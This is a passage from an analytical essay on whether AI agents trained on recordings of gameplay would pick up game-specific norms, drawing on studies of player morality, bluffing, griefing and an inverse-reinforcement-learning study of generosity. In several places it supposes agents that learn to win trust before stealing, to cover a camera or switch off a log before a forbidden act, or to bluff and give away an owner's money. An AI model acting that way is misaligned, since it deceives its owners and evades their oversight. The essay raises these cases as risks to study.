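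People can talk differently about dilemmas without behaving differently, so later researchers asked about conduct. Kavussanu and Ring (2021), in *Bracketed morality in adolescent football players*, surveyed 190 boys and then a separate group of 296 boys and 306 girls. Players rated how often they did various things to teammates and opponents in football and to classmates at school, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The harmful acts towards opponents ranged from distracting them to trying to injure them.

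In the larger group, football players reported treating opponents worse than classmates by an average of 0.13 points. Among girls the gap was about 0.16 at every age. Twelve-year-old boys reported treating opponents better than classmates by 0.16, but eighteen-year-old boys reported treating them worse by 0.44. Players encouraged their teammates more often than their classmates, by 0.52 points in the smaller group and 0.23 in the larger, though they helped opponents less.

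Kavussanu and Ring estimated that only 0.03 of the 0.13 points came from moral disengagement, the ways people switch off their own moral standards for an act. For example, players agreed somewhat more readily that insults don't really hurt anyone when the insults were between players. All of these figures depend on what teenagers were willing to admit. They also mix harm the game permits with real harm, such as trying to injure an opponent, which the laws of football forbid. Still, they suggest that play changes how people treat one another by fairly small amounts, and not always for the worse.

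### Carr's poker player goes to the office

Albert Carr argued in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968) that business people may bluff as poker players do. Lee (2006) summarizes the argument in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*: bluffing is permissible in poker, and running a business is like playing poker, so bluffing is permissible in running a business. Carr expected business people to obey the law and avoid malicious lies, but within those limits he thought that people take on a new role at work, with different standards.

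Lee asks which feature of poker suspends ordinary morality, and whether business shares it. *The Moral Poker Face* suggests an answer while criticising a similar argument by the mathematician László Mérő, who had defended bluffing in everyday life. Poker players all know that anyone may bluff, but people in everyday situations don't share that knowledge, and neither do many people whom a business affects. A pensioner who buys a faulty boiler hasn't agreed to play a game, and an employee who needs her wages can't simply quit.

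*Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (2015) considers a seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest price he will take for his house, when he would accept $80,000. By the standard definition this is a lie, because the seller says something he knows to be false in order to deceive. It can also do harm that a poker bluff can't, since a poker bluff only moves chips from one player to another. If the buyer could pay at most $85,000, she may believe the seller and walk away from a sale that would have left them both better off.

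Carr's picture of games is also too narrow. According to *Of Dice and Men*, he treats all games as though they were poker, when only some involve bluffing. He also confuses business as a whole with business as one participant sees it. A sales director may feel that she is playing against rivals, but business also includes her customers and suppliers, many of whom aren't playing.

The teaching outline *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* separates Carr's description of how business people behave from his claim that they are right to behave that way. Even if most executives bluff and those who refuse lose out, the people misled by bluffing may still have a complaint. A defender of bluffing can make a stronger case by dropping the comparison with poker and arguing that all rational negotiators would endorse the practice. That argument is strongest for professionals who expect bluffing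 from each other and weakest for a first-time buyer who takes the seller at his word.

Carr comes closest here to importing a play norm on purpose, but he would reject that description because he thought business had its own norms, which allowed bluffing. Whether a software agent that bluffs in a negotiation is importing a play norm depends on whether he was right about that negotiation, not on how many executives bluff. So a test for import needs a judgement about which norm applies, and people who have thought hard about bluffing in business still disagree. Carr could at least give reasons for thinking bluffing was allowed, whereas an agent that learned to bluff by behavioural cloning would have acquired the habit without any such reasons.

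### Betrayal, griefing and the basket

In *EVE Online*, players form corporations, pool their ships and money, and sometimes rob one another. In 2005 a group called the Guiding Hand Social Club spent about a year infiltrating a rival corporation, then destroyed its leader's ship and emptied its hangars. The game's norms permitted this harm. The victims had chosen a game known for treachery, and what they lost existed only inside it. But they may not have consented to every kind of harm involved. Someone who had talked every night for a year to a person he took for a friend could feel betrayed by the false friendship, apart from any loss in the game.

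An accountant who spent a year earning a real firm's trust and then stole from it could go to prison. In the game, a thirty-second clip of such a theft might show only a character moving goods from a hangar to a ship, as an honest member does when making a delivery. An agent trained on that clip would learn to load a ship, which is harmless. An agent trained on the whole year might learn to cooperate until people trusted it with something worth taking, which is a far worse habit for an agent with access to a company's accounts. More context can therefore make a recording more dangerous to train on as well as easier to interpret.

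Griefing means spoiling other people's play on purpose. A player might stand in a doorway for ten minutes so that his teammates can't get out. The program allows this, and in another match a player could block the same doorway to hold off the enemy. But his teammates agreed to face opponents, not to have one of their own side ruin the match, so they haven't consented to what he does. Wasting ten minutes of a game does slight harm, but it harms real people, and it can turn into harassment if the griefer follows one of them from match to match. A delivery robot that learned from him to block corridors would be copying misconduct, not a play norm.

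*Crashing a virtual funeral* (Luck, 2009) discusses a case from an online role-playing game about which people's intuitions differ. The best-known incident of this kind happened in *World of Warcraft* in 2006, when players held a funeral in the game for a player who had died in real life, and a rival group attacked and killed the mourners' characters. The attackers could point out that the mourners had gathered in an area where players were free to kill one another, and the mourners could answer that they were grieving for a real person and that the attackers knew it.

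The mourners seem to have the better case. Players who join a game that allows ambushes consent to losing fights, but it is hard to read that as consent to having strangers break up a memorial. The same attack in the same place a day earlier would have been permissible. The difference was why the players had gathered, and the only visible sign of that might have been a crowd of characters standing unusually still.

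The basket trick comes from the *Elder Scrolls* series of fantasy games; Świechowski and Ślęzak place it in *Oblivion*. Characters react to a theft only if they notice it, so a player can put a basket over a shopkeeper's head and steal the stock. Świechowski and Ślęzak take this as a sign that the game simulates perception fairly realistically but lacks a robust version of the social norm against stealing.

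When someone playing alone uses a flaw in the program to cheat a shopkeeper, the harm is fictional. The shopkeeper is software, and the designers are more likely to be amused than to feel cheated. If players shared the world and competed for money in it, the same exploit would harm everyone who earned their money honestly, unless they had accepted such tricks. Exploits can therefore be classed as fictional, permitted or real harm, depending on who loses by them, and don't need a category of their own.

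Outside the game, though, the trick may be more troublesome than robbery with a sword. A robot that drew a weapon on a shopkeeper would alarm everyone at once, but one that had learned to block the view before taking things might cover a security camera. A software agent might switch off a log before doing something its owner had forbidden. The player may have cared only about whether the basket would work, but the recording shows her making sure that nobody can see her and then stealing, as a careful thief would.

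## How players choose when a game lets them do wrong

The case for import assumes that people do things in games that they would not do elsewhere, and research on players supports this unevenly. People who would never hit anyone spend whole evenings shooting in games, because shooting is the ordinary activity of many popular ones. But when a game offers players an explicit moral choice, most of them are kind, at least the first time through.

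### Choices with a good and an evil option

Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, recorded 75 people playing the first full act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. The player begins as a newborn and grows up making decisions, so the character has no moral history to follow. The volunteers were 18 to 24 years old and spent an average of 7.5 hours a week on video games, according to Medical News Today. Before playing, they answered a questionnaire that measures how much weight a person gives to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Weaver and Lewis then coded the moral decisions in the recordings.

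Most players treated the game's characters much as they would have treated people, and their questionnaire answers predicted some of the differences between players. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier, but they enjoyed the game no less. In an interview for Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver said that the players who killed or stole for gain were the ones who had experience with this game or similar ones and were trying to build a stronger character.

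The Conversation's *Videogames and morality* objects that a kind choice in a role-playing game may not express the player's own morals. She may have decided that her character is a do-gooder who wouldn't steal. A player who knows the studio's earlier games might also treat the sweetroll scene in *Fallout 3* as an in-joke. These are good reasons not to infer a player's values from a single decision. But players' answers to a questionnaire about morality predicted what they did, which should not have happened if most of them were simply playing a stock hero.

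Players' past experience with a game matters to how they choose, because many finish it and start again. In *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, Lange (2014) surveyed 1,067 people recruited through Twitter, Reddit and a games blog. About 39% said they usually played only once through games that let them do wrong. Of these, 59% played a good character and 5% an evil one, while most of the others decided case by case.

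Another 60% said they usually played more than once. On their first playthrough, 63% of them played good and 9% evil. On the second, 49% played evil, 35% neutral and 16% good. Four in five said they always or usually followed their own morality the first time through. One respondent described playing first as "the lawful good hero" and then as "the chaotic evil backstabber".

If everyone who replays a game does so exactly once, Lange's figures imply that about 7% of first playthroughs are evil, compared with about 23% of all playthroughs. Training data for an agent would therefore contain about three times the share of evil playthroughs if it included every playthrough instead of only first ones.

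Game companies' own counts show the same pattern and have the same ambiguity. Lange quotes Peter Molyneux, the designer of *Fable*, complaining that only ten percent of players took the evil path after his team had spent months making it. BioWare reported that two-thirds of *Mass Effect 3* players took the good path, Paragon, and a third took the harsher one, Renegade. Neither figure separates first playthroughs from later ones. Renegade is also a poor measure of evil play, because a Renegade is still the hero, only more ruthless.

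It is hard to tell how much these players gave up by being good. Some of Lange's respondents said that evil characters in *Fable* made far more money, and one complained that the good path often kept a player poor. But most thought the good path was more rewarding overall, and 82% said they cared mainly about the story, so a player who turns down a bribe may not lose anything she wanted.

People may even behave better in games than outside them, because being good in a game takes little sacrifice. Consalvo, Busch and Jong interviewed about two dozen players for *Playing a better me* (2016) and concluded that they "rehearse their ethos" through a game's moral choices, while its length, its options and the look of its characters influence what they choose. Suppose a player gives every beggar in a city a hundred coins because she likes to think of herself as generous and has thousands to spare.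 She would not do this on her way to work, but a shopping agent that copied her behavior in the game would give away its owner's money.

### When players follow their conscience

In *The "Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames" Model*, Hartmann describes an experiment that Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel published in 2012 to find out when players consult their morals. Participants played a modified computer game and repeatedly chose between upholding and violating a moral concern. When the concern mattered a great deal to them, they more often upheld it. When it did not, they were equally likely to choose either option. Joeckel and his colleagues called this "gut or game", meaning that people follow a moral intuition when a scene provokes one and otherwise just play the game. *The effect of moral intuitions on decisions in video game play* later repeated the research and extended it to concerns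 that were only temporarily on a player's mind.

The result makes averages hard to interpret. In a hypothetical scene about disobeying a commander, 40 of 100 players care strongly about authority, and 36 of them obey. The other 60 have no strong feelings and split evenly, so 66 players obey in all. A minority strongly favours obedience and the majority is indifferent, but an observer who saw only the total might conclude that the whole group mildly favours it. Behavioural cloning would blend the two groups, as it would the first-time and returning visitors to the potion shop.

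Some players choose according to the score instead. Researchers at Macquarie University built a story game called *The Great Fire* with a morality meter, which rates the player's conduct as good or bad. According to Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was clear and relied on it when the choice was ambiguous. About 10% tended to make any decision that might help them win. Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* describes an earlier study by the same team, in which some players used the meter as a moral guide while others tried to maximise it. Both groups would look equally virtuous in a recording, but the maximisers would presumably act cruelly if the designers reversed the meter.

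Holl and Melzer's *Moral Minds in Gaming* examines players' choices on a larger scale, using worldwide player statistics from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids who begin to act for themselves. It classes 73.21% of the decisions in those statistics as morally relevant. On average, about 62% of players chose the moral option. They were more likely to do so when they had little time to decide and when the scene involved nonhuman characters.

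Statistics from the public can't show what caused a choice, so Holl and Melzer also ran a laboratory experiment. In *Kill or Spare*, 101 people played four chapters of the game for about 55 minutes and faced up to thirteen moral decisions. Beforehand, some were told that their character was moral, some were told that it was immoral, and the rest were told nothing. Players in all three groups mostly acted morally, and those under time pressure did so more often.

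These results count against the idea that people are kind in games only after working out that kindness benefits them, because players in a hurry have less time to calculate. They might also pick whichever option the game makes most prominent. *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* examines how the mechanics and framing of *Detroit*, and its developers' biases, influence players' moral decisions. The story probably also contributes a lot to the effect of nonhuman characters, since the game is designed to make players sympathise with androids, while the nonhuman characters in a shooter are more likely to be the monsters.

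### Violence and the cues that reduce guilt

Most shooting games don't let the player spare the enemy. Weaver thinks that without this choice, players lose sight of the morality of their actions. He said in a talk, reported in the Daily Utah Chronicle's *Indiana prof studies moral angle in video games* (2013), that violence then becomes "just a response to attack" and the player has to "push those buttons to make these things go away".

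Hartmann believes that players know a character is unreal but still respond to it automatically as though it were alive, just as filmgoers flinch at a monster. Shooting it for no good reason would therefore make them feel guilty. Commercial games avoid this by supplying cues for moral disengagement, such as an evil enemy, orders from a superior or a battlefield where suffering is brief. Hartmann takes these cues from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which was developed to explain how soldiers and others can do terrible things without condemning themselves.

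Hartmann and Vorderer (2010), in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, tested such cues in two experiments. In one, they modified the military shooter *Operation Flashpoint*. All participants watched an introduction showing United Nations soldiers approaching a torture camp to liberate it. Half then played a UN soldier, and half played a paramilitary defending the camp. The defenders felt guiltier, although both groups spent their time shooting soldiers. In a separate experiment by Hartmann, Toz and Brandon, participants learned the names, jobs and family circumstances of some of the characters they had to shoot.

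| Cue | Reported effect on guilt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A just cause | Less guilt | Hartmann and Vorderer |
| Framing the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment" | Less guilt | Hartmann and Vorderer |
| Familiarity with the game | Less guilt | Hartmann and Vorderer |
| Opponents who look nonhuman | No effect in one experiment; less guilt in another, by Lin | Hartmann and Vorderer; Hartmann |
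| Facts about the target's life | More guilt, especially among empathetic players | Hartmann |

The evidence on two other cues is less clear. Hartmann and Vorderer's 2010 summary reports that it made no difference whether opponents were to blame for something or whether the game distorted the consequences of violence, but Hartmann's later article cites the same work as evidence that both matter. The original summary is probably safer to rely on because it states the null results explicitly. The conflict may come partly from the difference between what a game shows and what players notice, since players who perceived less mayhem did feel less guilty.

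A short recording leaves out several of the cues that make violence feel acceptable to players. The torture camp appeared in the introduction, and a player's familiarity with a game comes from weeks of play. A thirty-second clip from the middle of the battle would show the uniforms but not what the two sides were fighting for. An agent trained on that clip could learn to shoot people in the other uniform without learning about the cause that made the shooting feel acceptable.

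Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, disputes that a game's fictional justification for violence counts as moral disengagement, which means misrepresenting an immoral act to oneself in order to justify it. A general does this when he calls dead civilians "collateral damage." But a player who shoots invading aliens may understand accurately that the aliens are invading in the story and that nobody is hurt in real life.

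The criticism seems right about much ordinary play, but it doesn't refute the torture-camp result, in which players who fought for the wrong side felt guiltier even though they hurt nobody either. Perhaps players needed no trick to feel fine when the cause was good, and felt bad only when the story gave them a reason to. On that view, a game can cause guilt, but players don't feel it by default and designers don't have to suppress it. The experiments don't show which account is right, because they compare justified with unjustified killing and have no neutral condition.

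### Whether bad conduct in a game dulls or sharpens conscience

Guilt over a fictional wrong might do some good. In *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive*, Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2014) asked 185 students either to play a modified shooter or to write about a memory. The players spent about ten minutes as a terrorist or a UN soldier, while the writers described something they felt guilty about or an ordinary day. Everyone then rated their guilt and answered the questionnaire on the five moral concerns.

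People who played terrorists felt guiltier than those who played UN soldiers, with averages of 4.55 and 3.24. People who wrote about a real misdeed they remembered felt guiltier still, averaging 5.79. Among the players, those who felt guiltier gave more weight to care and fairness, the two concerns that unjust killing violates, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.35. Guilt did not correlate significantly with the other three concerns, or with any of the five among people who wrote about a memory. Grizzard and colleagues concluded that behaving badly in a game can make players more sensitive to wrongdoing if it makes them feel guilty.

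The second step of that argument is weaker than the first. Playing the terrorist very likely caused the guilt, because the researchers assigned roles at random. But they did not assign guilt, and people who care more about fairness may feel guiltier about shooting UN soldiers. Grizzard and colleagues reply that Weaver and Lewis found almost no correlation between players' moral concerns before play and their guilt afterwards. This supports their argument, but the earlier study used a different game, in which players chose their own misdeeds. The direct associations between playing the terrorist and concern for care (0.07) and fairness (0.13) were too small to distinguish from chance.

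The study's exclusions may matter more for the first premise. The researchers excluded 30 of the 98 players because they could not correctly say afterwards whether they had played a terrorist or a UN soldier. The game's moral set-up had apparently made no impression on them, even though it was the point of the experiment and they had finished playing minutes before. Much of the violence in recorded gameplay may come from players like these, who see themselves as neither wicked nor justified because they are thinking about where to aim.

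Guilt also fades with repeated play. In *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games’ Ability to Elicit Guilt*, Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017) had people play versions of the same violent game on four days, in different roles. According to the University at Buffalo (2016), repetition reduced their guilt over both that game and other violent games, though Grizzard called the reason a mystery. Players may be growing callous towards characters, or just getting better at seeing them as targets. In either case, the keenest players record the most hours, so an archive of gameplay will come disproportionately from people whose guilt has faded.

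### ArcheAge and the end of the world

The victims discussed so far are fictional, but in *ArcheAge*, an online fantasy game, they can be other players. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses records from an eleven-week trial that the developer, XLGames, ran before the game's release. The records cover 81,174 players and about 275 million actions. Everyone's character and possessions would disappear when the trial ended in February 2012, so punishment was about to become meaningless.

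The game permits killing in battle but penalizes murder, which means killing a player of one's own character race. Murders were common relative to battle kills at the start, when players were trying out the combat and newcomers were easy victims. They then declined, but became more common again in about the last third of the trial. Kang and colleagues had expected the later increase because they thought people would feel freer to break rules once no penalty could last.

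But only 334 players, or 0.4% of everyone who had taken part, committed a murder in the last two weeks. The share among those still playing must have been higher, since many had left by then. Kang and colleagues sorted the 334 into four groups by their activities in the game, and one group's murders rose sharply towards the end. Some of the others had been killing people all along.

Most players responded to the approaching end in gentler ways. They sent more mail and formed more parties, and their chat in the social channels did not become gloomier. They gave up on improving their characters, completing fewer quests and gaining fewer levels, because they would have no time to use a stronger character.

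Kang and colleagues then compared players who stayed until the end with players who quit earlier. They looked at people who had logged in on at least five days, and counted an action as surging if its frequency on a player's last day was more than two standard deviations above that player's average. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions most likely to surge for those who quit, and 48th for those who stayed.

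Neither the players who quit early nor those who stayed to the end had any penalty to fear, so if penalties alone had restrained players, both groups should have started killing others. Kang and colleagues suggest that the quitters had lost their attachment to the game while those who stayed felt some loyalty to it. That seems plausible, and spending the last evening with friends may also have helped. The difference is more striking because the people who stayed held back even when killing would have done the least harm. Someone killed an hour before the end would soon have lost everything anyway, whereas a quitter's victim had to carry on playing.

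The study has limits. XLGames had already run three such trials, so some players knew what the end would be like. The logs also do not record motives, and some of what the software counted as murder might have been fights that friends arranged for fun. But the logs show what players did rather than what they say about themselves, and they suggest that many players follow norms towards one another even when no rule still enforces them.

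### Testing the pattern

These findings seem to show that players are kind where a game presents a moral choice and harm freely where harm is its ordinary activity, but lasting consequences may also matter. Popular Science suggests that players shoot pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto* more from curiosity than malice, because the game lets them start again almost where they left off and nobody in its city remembers what they did. In a game with lasting consequences, a player who robbed a bar might return to find the residents unfriendly.

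In Lange's survey, 43% of respondents said they had once refused to commit an act in a game because it was too vile, though some of the acts they named weren't optional. Several named a torture scene in *Grand Theft Auto V* that the player has to go through to continue. Others named "No Russian", a mission in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in which the player joins a massacre at an airport. One respondent wrote, "I just didn't shoot anyone." In *Skyrim*, few players kill the friendly dragon Paarthurnax, although the story encourages it.

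Players can see a choice as moral even when the game doesn't label it that way. Many people who run over pedestrians for fun are disgusted by a torture scene in the same game, probably because the victim is helpless and visibly suffers at length. This agrees with the finding that players feel guiltier once they know something about their target. It also suggests that players find it easy to kill ordinary enemies in a shooter because those enemies shoot back and have no names.

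*Spec Ops: The Line* offers a rough test of how labels affect players' choices. In one scene, an angry crowd surrounds the player and throws stones. No menu appears, but the player can drive the crowd away without killing anyone, for example by firing into the air. Lange reports that 22% of players on the online store Steam had earned the award for the nonviolent response and 31.6% had earned the award for the violent one. About 59% of the awards went to the violent response, compared with the third of *Mass Effect 3* players who took the harsher path. Lange concludes that designers can reliably get players to do wrong by hiding the heroic option.

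That conclusion is probably right in part, but the comparison is loose. Someone who played twice could hold both awards, and the count doesn't show how many people realised they had a peaceful option. The crowd was also injuring the player's character, which would give some players a reason to shoot even with a menu. Differences between the people who buy each game may also explain part of the result. A proper test would give the same players the same scene with and without a labelled choice.

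Individual differences exist but are often smaller than one might expect. Women in Lange's survey chose much as men did, though they made up only 10% of respondents. Among the 63 men who switched from a male to a female character for their second playthrough, 65% played her as evil, compared with 44% of the 166 who kept a male character. A less familiar body might make wrongdoing easier, or players who want a change may just like to change several things at once. *Game Violence and Moral Distress* found, in an online experiment with 313 people, that those with traits such as sadism and psychopathy tended to like violent games more, but the traits did not affect how much distress a violent clip or text caused.

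Players' accounts of themselves don't always match the records. Only 1% of Lange's respondents said they did not finish their games, yet an industry count found that just 42% of *Mass Effect 3* players had finished it. Either her volunteers were unusually persistent or they misremembered how often they finish games, in which case they may also have exaggerated how well they behave in them. Hartmann notes a similar mismatch over violence. Most players tell interviewers that they don't feel bad about it because it isn't real, but players who rate their feelings straight after an unjustified killing do report guilt. Self-reports and records agree better on moral choices, since recorded sessions of *Fallout 3* also show that most players were kind.

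A recording of a kind player may contain few examples of kindness for an agent to copy. Suppose a player shoots raiders in *Fallout 3* for an hour, then spares a prisoner by selecting a line of dialogue. If the recorder notes ten actions a second, the fighting yields 36,000 examples of moving, aiming and firing, while sparing the prisoner yields one button press in a menu. Behavioural cloning gives each example the same weight, so the agent would learn a lot about fighting and almost nothing about when to stop. Even that one example might be useless to a robot, which has no dialogue menu.

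## When conduct in a game matches conduct outside it

An agent could learn everyday norms from gameplay if the players were already following them. Players of *Fallout 3* seem to have done so to some extent, since their answers to a moral questionnaire predicted some of their choices in the game. Social scientists who use online games to study trade or epidemics also rely on players behaving as they would outside the game, and have argued for years about when they do.

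Conduct in a game can match conduct outside it in two ways. The rates may be equal, so that p(a | o, play) = p(a | o, everyday), or only the ranking may match, so that whoever is more generous in the game is also more generous outside it. Suppose Anna gives away half her supplies in a survival game and a tenth of her lunch at work, while Ben gives away a quarter of his supplies and a twentieth of his lunch. Anna is more generous than Ben in both settings, so the ranking matches. But an agent that cloned her play would give away half of its owner's stock, five times the share Anna would give away at work.

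### Williams's mapping principle

In "The Mapping Principle, and a Research Framework for Virtual Worlds" (2010), the communication researcher Dmitri Williams thought nobody knew how far behaviour carried over between games and life outside them. He saw a reason for doubt in their different risks and rewards, since a game character who dies feels no pain and soon comes back.

Williams proposed that researchers check a virtual measure as they would any other. A researcher who wants to use lending gold to fellow players as a measure of trust should ask whether lending gold looks like trust, then whether it agrees with another measure, such as a questionnaire. The hardest check is whether it predicts anything outside the game, such as whether the same people lend money to their neighbours. Williams thought this would depend on whether players felt the risks and costs as strongly as they would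 offline.

A result that passes these checks in one game may still fail in another. Williams listed features that could make the difference, including whether players compete or cooperate, whether they play a role, what their characters look like and what a player loses by acting. Group size matters too, because a finding about pairs may not hold for crowds. He also warned, in a passage quoted in the blog post *An endless map*, that "behavior in virtual spaces is governed by software as much as by laws". For example, a player who walks past a wounded stranger may be callous, or the game may not allow players to help.

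Some habits seem to carry over. The Psychologist reported on researchers who recorded 835 two-person encounters in the virtual world Second Life. Characters of the same gender kept further apart than characters of opposite genders, and the closer two characters stood, the less likely they were to face each other directly. People behave in much the same way in a lift. *Online Behavior is Real*, by Castronova, summarises two 2009 papers he co-wrote as finding that economic behaviour in virtual environments matches real behaviour, both for individuals and for whole economies. Ducheneaut (2010) was more guarded in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, suggesting that assuming a direct mapping could be too optimistic in some cases, though perhaps less often than one might expect.

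None of this shows much about moral restraint. People keep their distance without thinking about it, and a trader who wants a profit has the same reason to buy cheap in a game as in a market. But a player deciding whether to rob someone may have a reason in the game that she would not have outside it, such as knowing that nobody will be hurt.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an everyday value from how people played a game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino players to share more because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist.

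All participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen. A cook scores ten points by putting three onions in a pot and delivering the soup. Each round lasts 60 seconds. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which helps the other cook but takes time away from making soup. In the first round, the participant played on the left. The cook on the right was a bot, though participants did not know this, and it signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

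Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is only about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so many White players shared more than many Latino players did.

In the second round, the participants moved to the harder side. A randomly chosen half had a partner who passed them onions, and the other half had a partner who never did. When they returned to the easy side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the rest hardly changed. A minute with a generous partner therefore affected sharing about as much as the difference between the two groups, where the ratio was 1.7 (0.24 to 0.14).

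Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on the first round, before any partner could have had this effect. They extracted each stretch of play from picking up an onion to putting it down, 2,958 in all. In 476 of these (16%), the player gave the onion away. They described each moment with 18 numbers for things such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other player was holding an onion.

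The algorithm begins with an arbitrary reward function, trains an agent to maximise it, and compares the agent's behaviour with the players'. It then adjusts the reward for each situation s in proportion to

(how often the players were in s) − (how often the agent was in s).

For example, if players stood at the bridge more often than the agent did, the algorithm raises the reward for standing there. It repeats this process until the agent behaves much like the players did.

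On a scale where an onion in the cook's own pot was worth 1, the agent trained on White players valued an onion in the other cook's hands at 0.08, and the agent trained on Latino players valued it at 0.27. An agent trained only on examples of sharing valued it at 1, and one trained only on examples of keeping valued it at 0. Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in six new kitchens where helping required different amounts of walking. In all six, the agent trained on Latino players favoured sharing more than the agent trained on White players did.

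The last test used a donation task instead of the kitchen. One agent began with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lost 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the first agent could give the other 1 unit or keep what it had. Every six to ten steps, the first agent received 5, 10 or 15 units in wages and the other received 2. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players.

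A simplified calculation shows why. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which it had money, plus 0.08 or 0.27 for each step on which the other agent did. If it ran out, it lost that 1 and received a penalty of 1. Suppose a donation would keep the other agent in money for one more step but has probability p of later leaving the donor without money for one step. Donating is worthwhile if 2p is less than the reward for the other agent having money, so p must be below 4% for the agent trained on White players and below 13.5% for the agent trained on Latino players.

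The difference carried over partly because the researchers, not the agents, had matched onions in one task to money in the other. The researchers treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource".

No human participant faced the donation decision, so the test shows that an agent can apply a value inferred from a game to a different task, but not that the players held that value outside the game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the donation task to people from both groups. If those people chose differently from the agents, the agents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

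They also acknowledge other limits. They studied two groups and one kind of generosity, in a game with a single obvious way to be kind. They did not ask participants about their thoughts or intentions towards the other cook. Participants earned two dollars regardless of how many soups they made, so giving away an onion took a few seconds and lost them some points but did not reduce their pay. Paying them by the soup might have changed the difference between the groups.

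The Latino group also had a higher proportion of men, at 48% compared with 22% of the White group. Men shared more than women in the first round, and this difference was twice as large as the overall difference between the cultural groups. Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino players still shared significantly more after they controlled for gender. But they trained each agent on everyone in its group, so part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may reflect the different proportions of men.

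Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's account of the work that a company could use this approach to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. That would require games in which people reliably show those values, and one minute of making soup provides little evidence of them.

### If the game had invited selfishness

The cooking game made kindness easy to think of. One cook had an obvious and unfair disadvantage, there was a signal for requesting help, and the bridge was useful only for sharing. But a clock and two scores were always visible, which may have encouraged players to compete.

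Suppose an algorithm infers the value w + g, where w is how much a player cares about the other person's success and g is the game's effect, positive or negative. If the researchers called the game Kitchen War and offered a prize to whoever beat the other cook by the most, g might fall by 0.3. The algorithm would then infer −0.03 for the Latino players and −0.22 for the White players. Both agents would keep all their money in the donation task, even though the people who trained them would be no less generous at home than before.

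The difference between the groups would still be 0.19, because subtracting one value from the other cancels g. A comparison between groups can therefore be more trustworthy than either group's value, as long as the game affects both groups equally and some people in each still share. If the prize were so large that nobody shared, there would be no difference between the recordings of the two groups.

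A game may not affect both groups equally. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study by Lee Cronk in which Maasai men played an economic game about trust differently when Cronk related it to a local gift-giving tradition. That framing would presumably have meant little to players who did not know the tradition.

Even the name of a game can change how people play it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed this in "The Name of the Game" (2004) with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots. Some players heard it called the Wall Street Game and others heard it called the Community Game.

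Players faced the same choices under both names, but players of the Wall Street Game were far less likely to cooperate, and most of them finished with fewer points, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024). When people who knew the players predicted how they would behave, they greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and their predictions failed to distinguish the players who cooperated from those who defected.

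Inverse reinforcement learning would give a misleading answer here if the algorithm had no information about the names. Suppose two players get 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player who thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect can expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Her partner can expect 4 points if she cooperates and 0.5 if she defects. By cooperating, she gives up 1.5 points and her partner gains 3.5, so cooperating makes sense if she values her partner's points at least 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, as much as her own.

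The algorithm would infer a value of at least 0.43 for each player who cooperated and at most 0.43 for each who defected. It would then rate players of the Community Game as kinder people, although the researchers had changed only the name. The name may have changed what players expected from their partners or what they thought was decent, and their moves alone don't show which.

It is also unclear which name gives the everyday rate. The same person may bargain hard with a car dealer in the morning and help a neighbour move house in the afternoon. Everyday life has its own frames, so anyone who claims that a game matches everyday life has to specify which part.

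### Real and imaginary mice

People can also choose differently just because a choice is real rather than hypothetical, even outside a game. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. They replaced the people with mice and death with a painful electric shock.

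In the real version, students at Ghent University entered a laboratory one at a time and saw five mice in one cage and one mouse in another, both connected to a shock machine. The experimenter said that the five would receive a shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

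Of the 192 students who faced real mice, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of those who imagined the mice said they would not press it. An agent that copied the imagined answers would therefore let the five mice suffer about twice as often as people did in the laboratory.

The students in the laboratory had also answered ten ordinary trolley problems online a week or two earlier. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, so the two did not even rank people the same way. However, students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person to save many felt less discomfort and had fewer doubts, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

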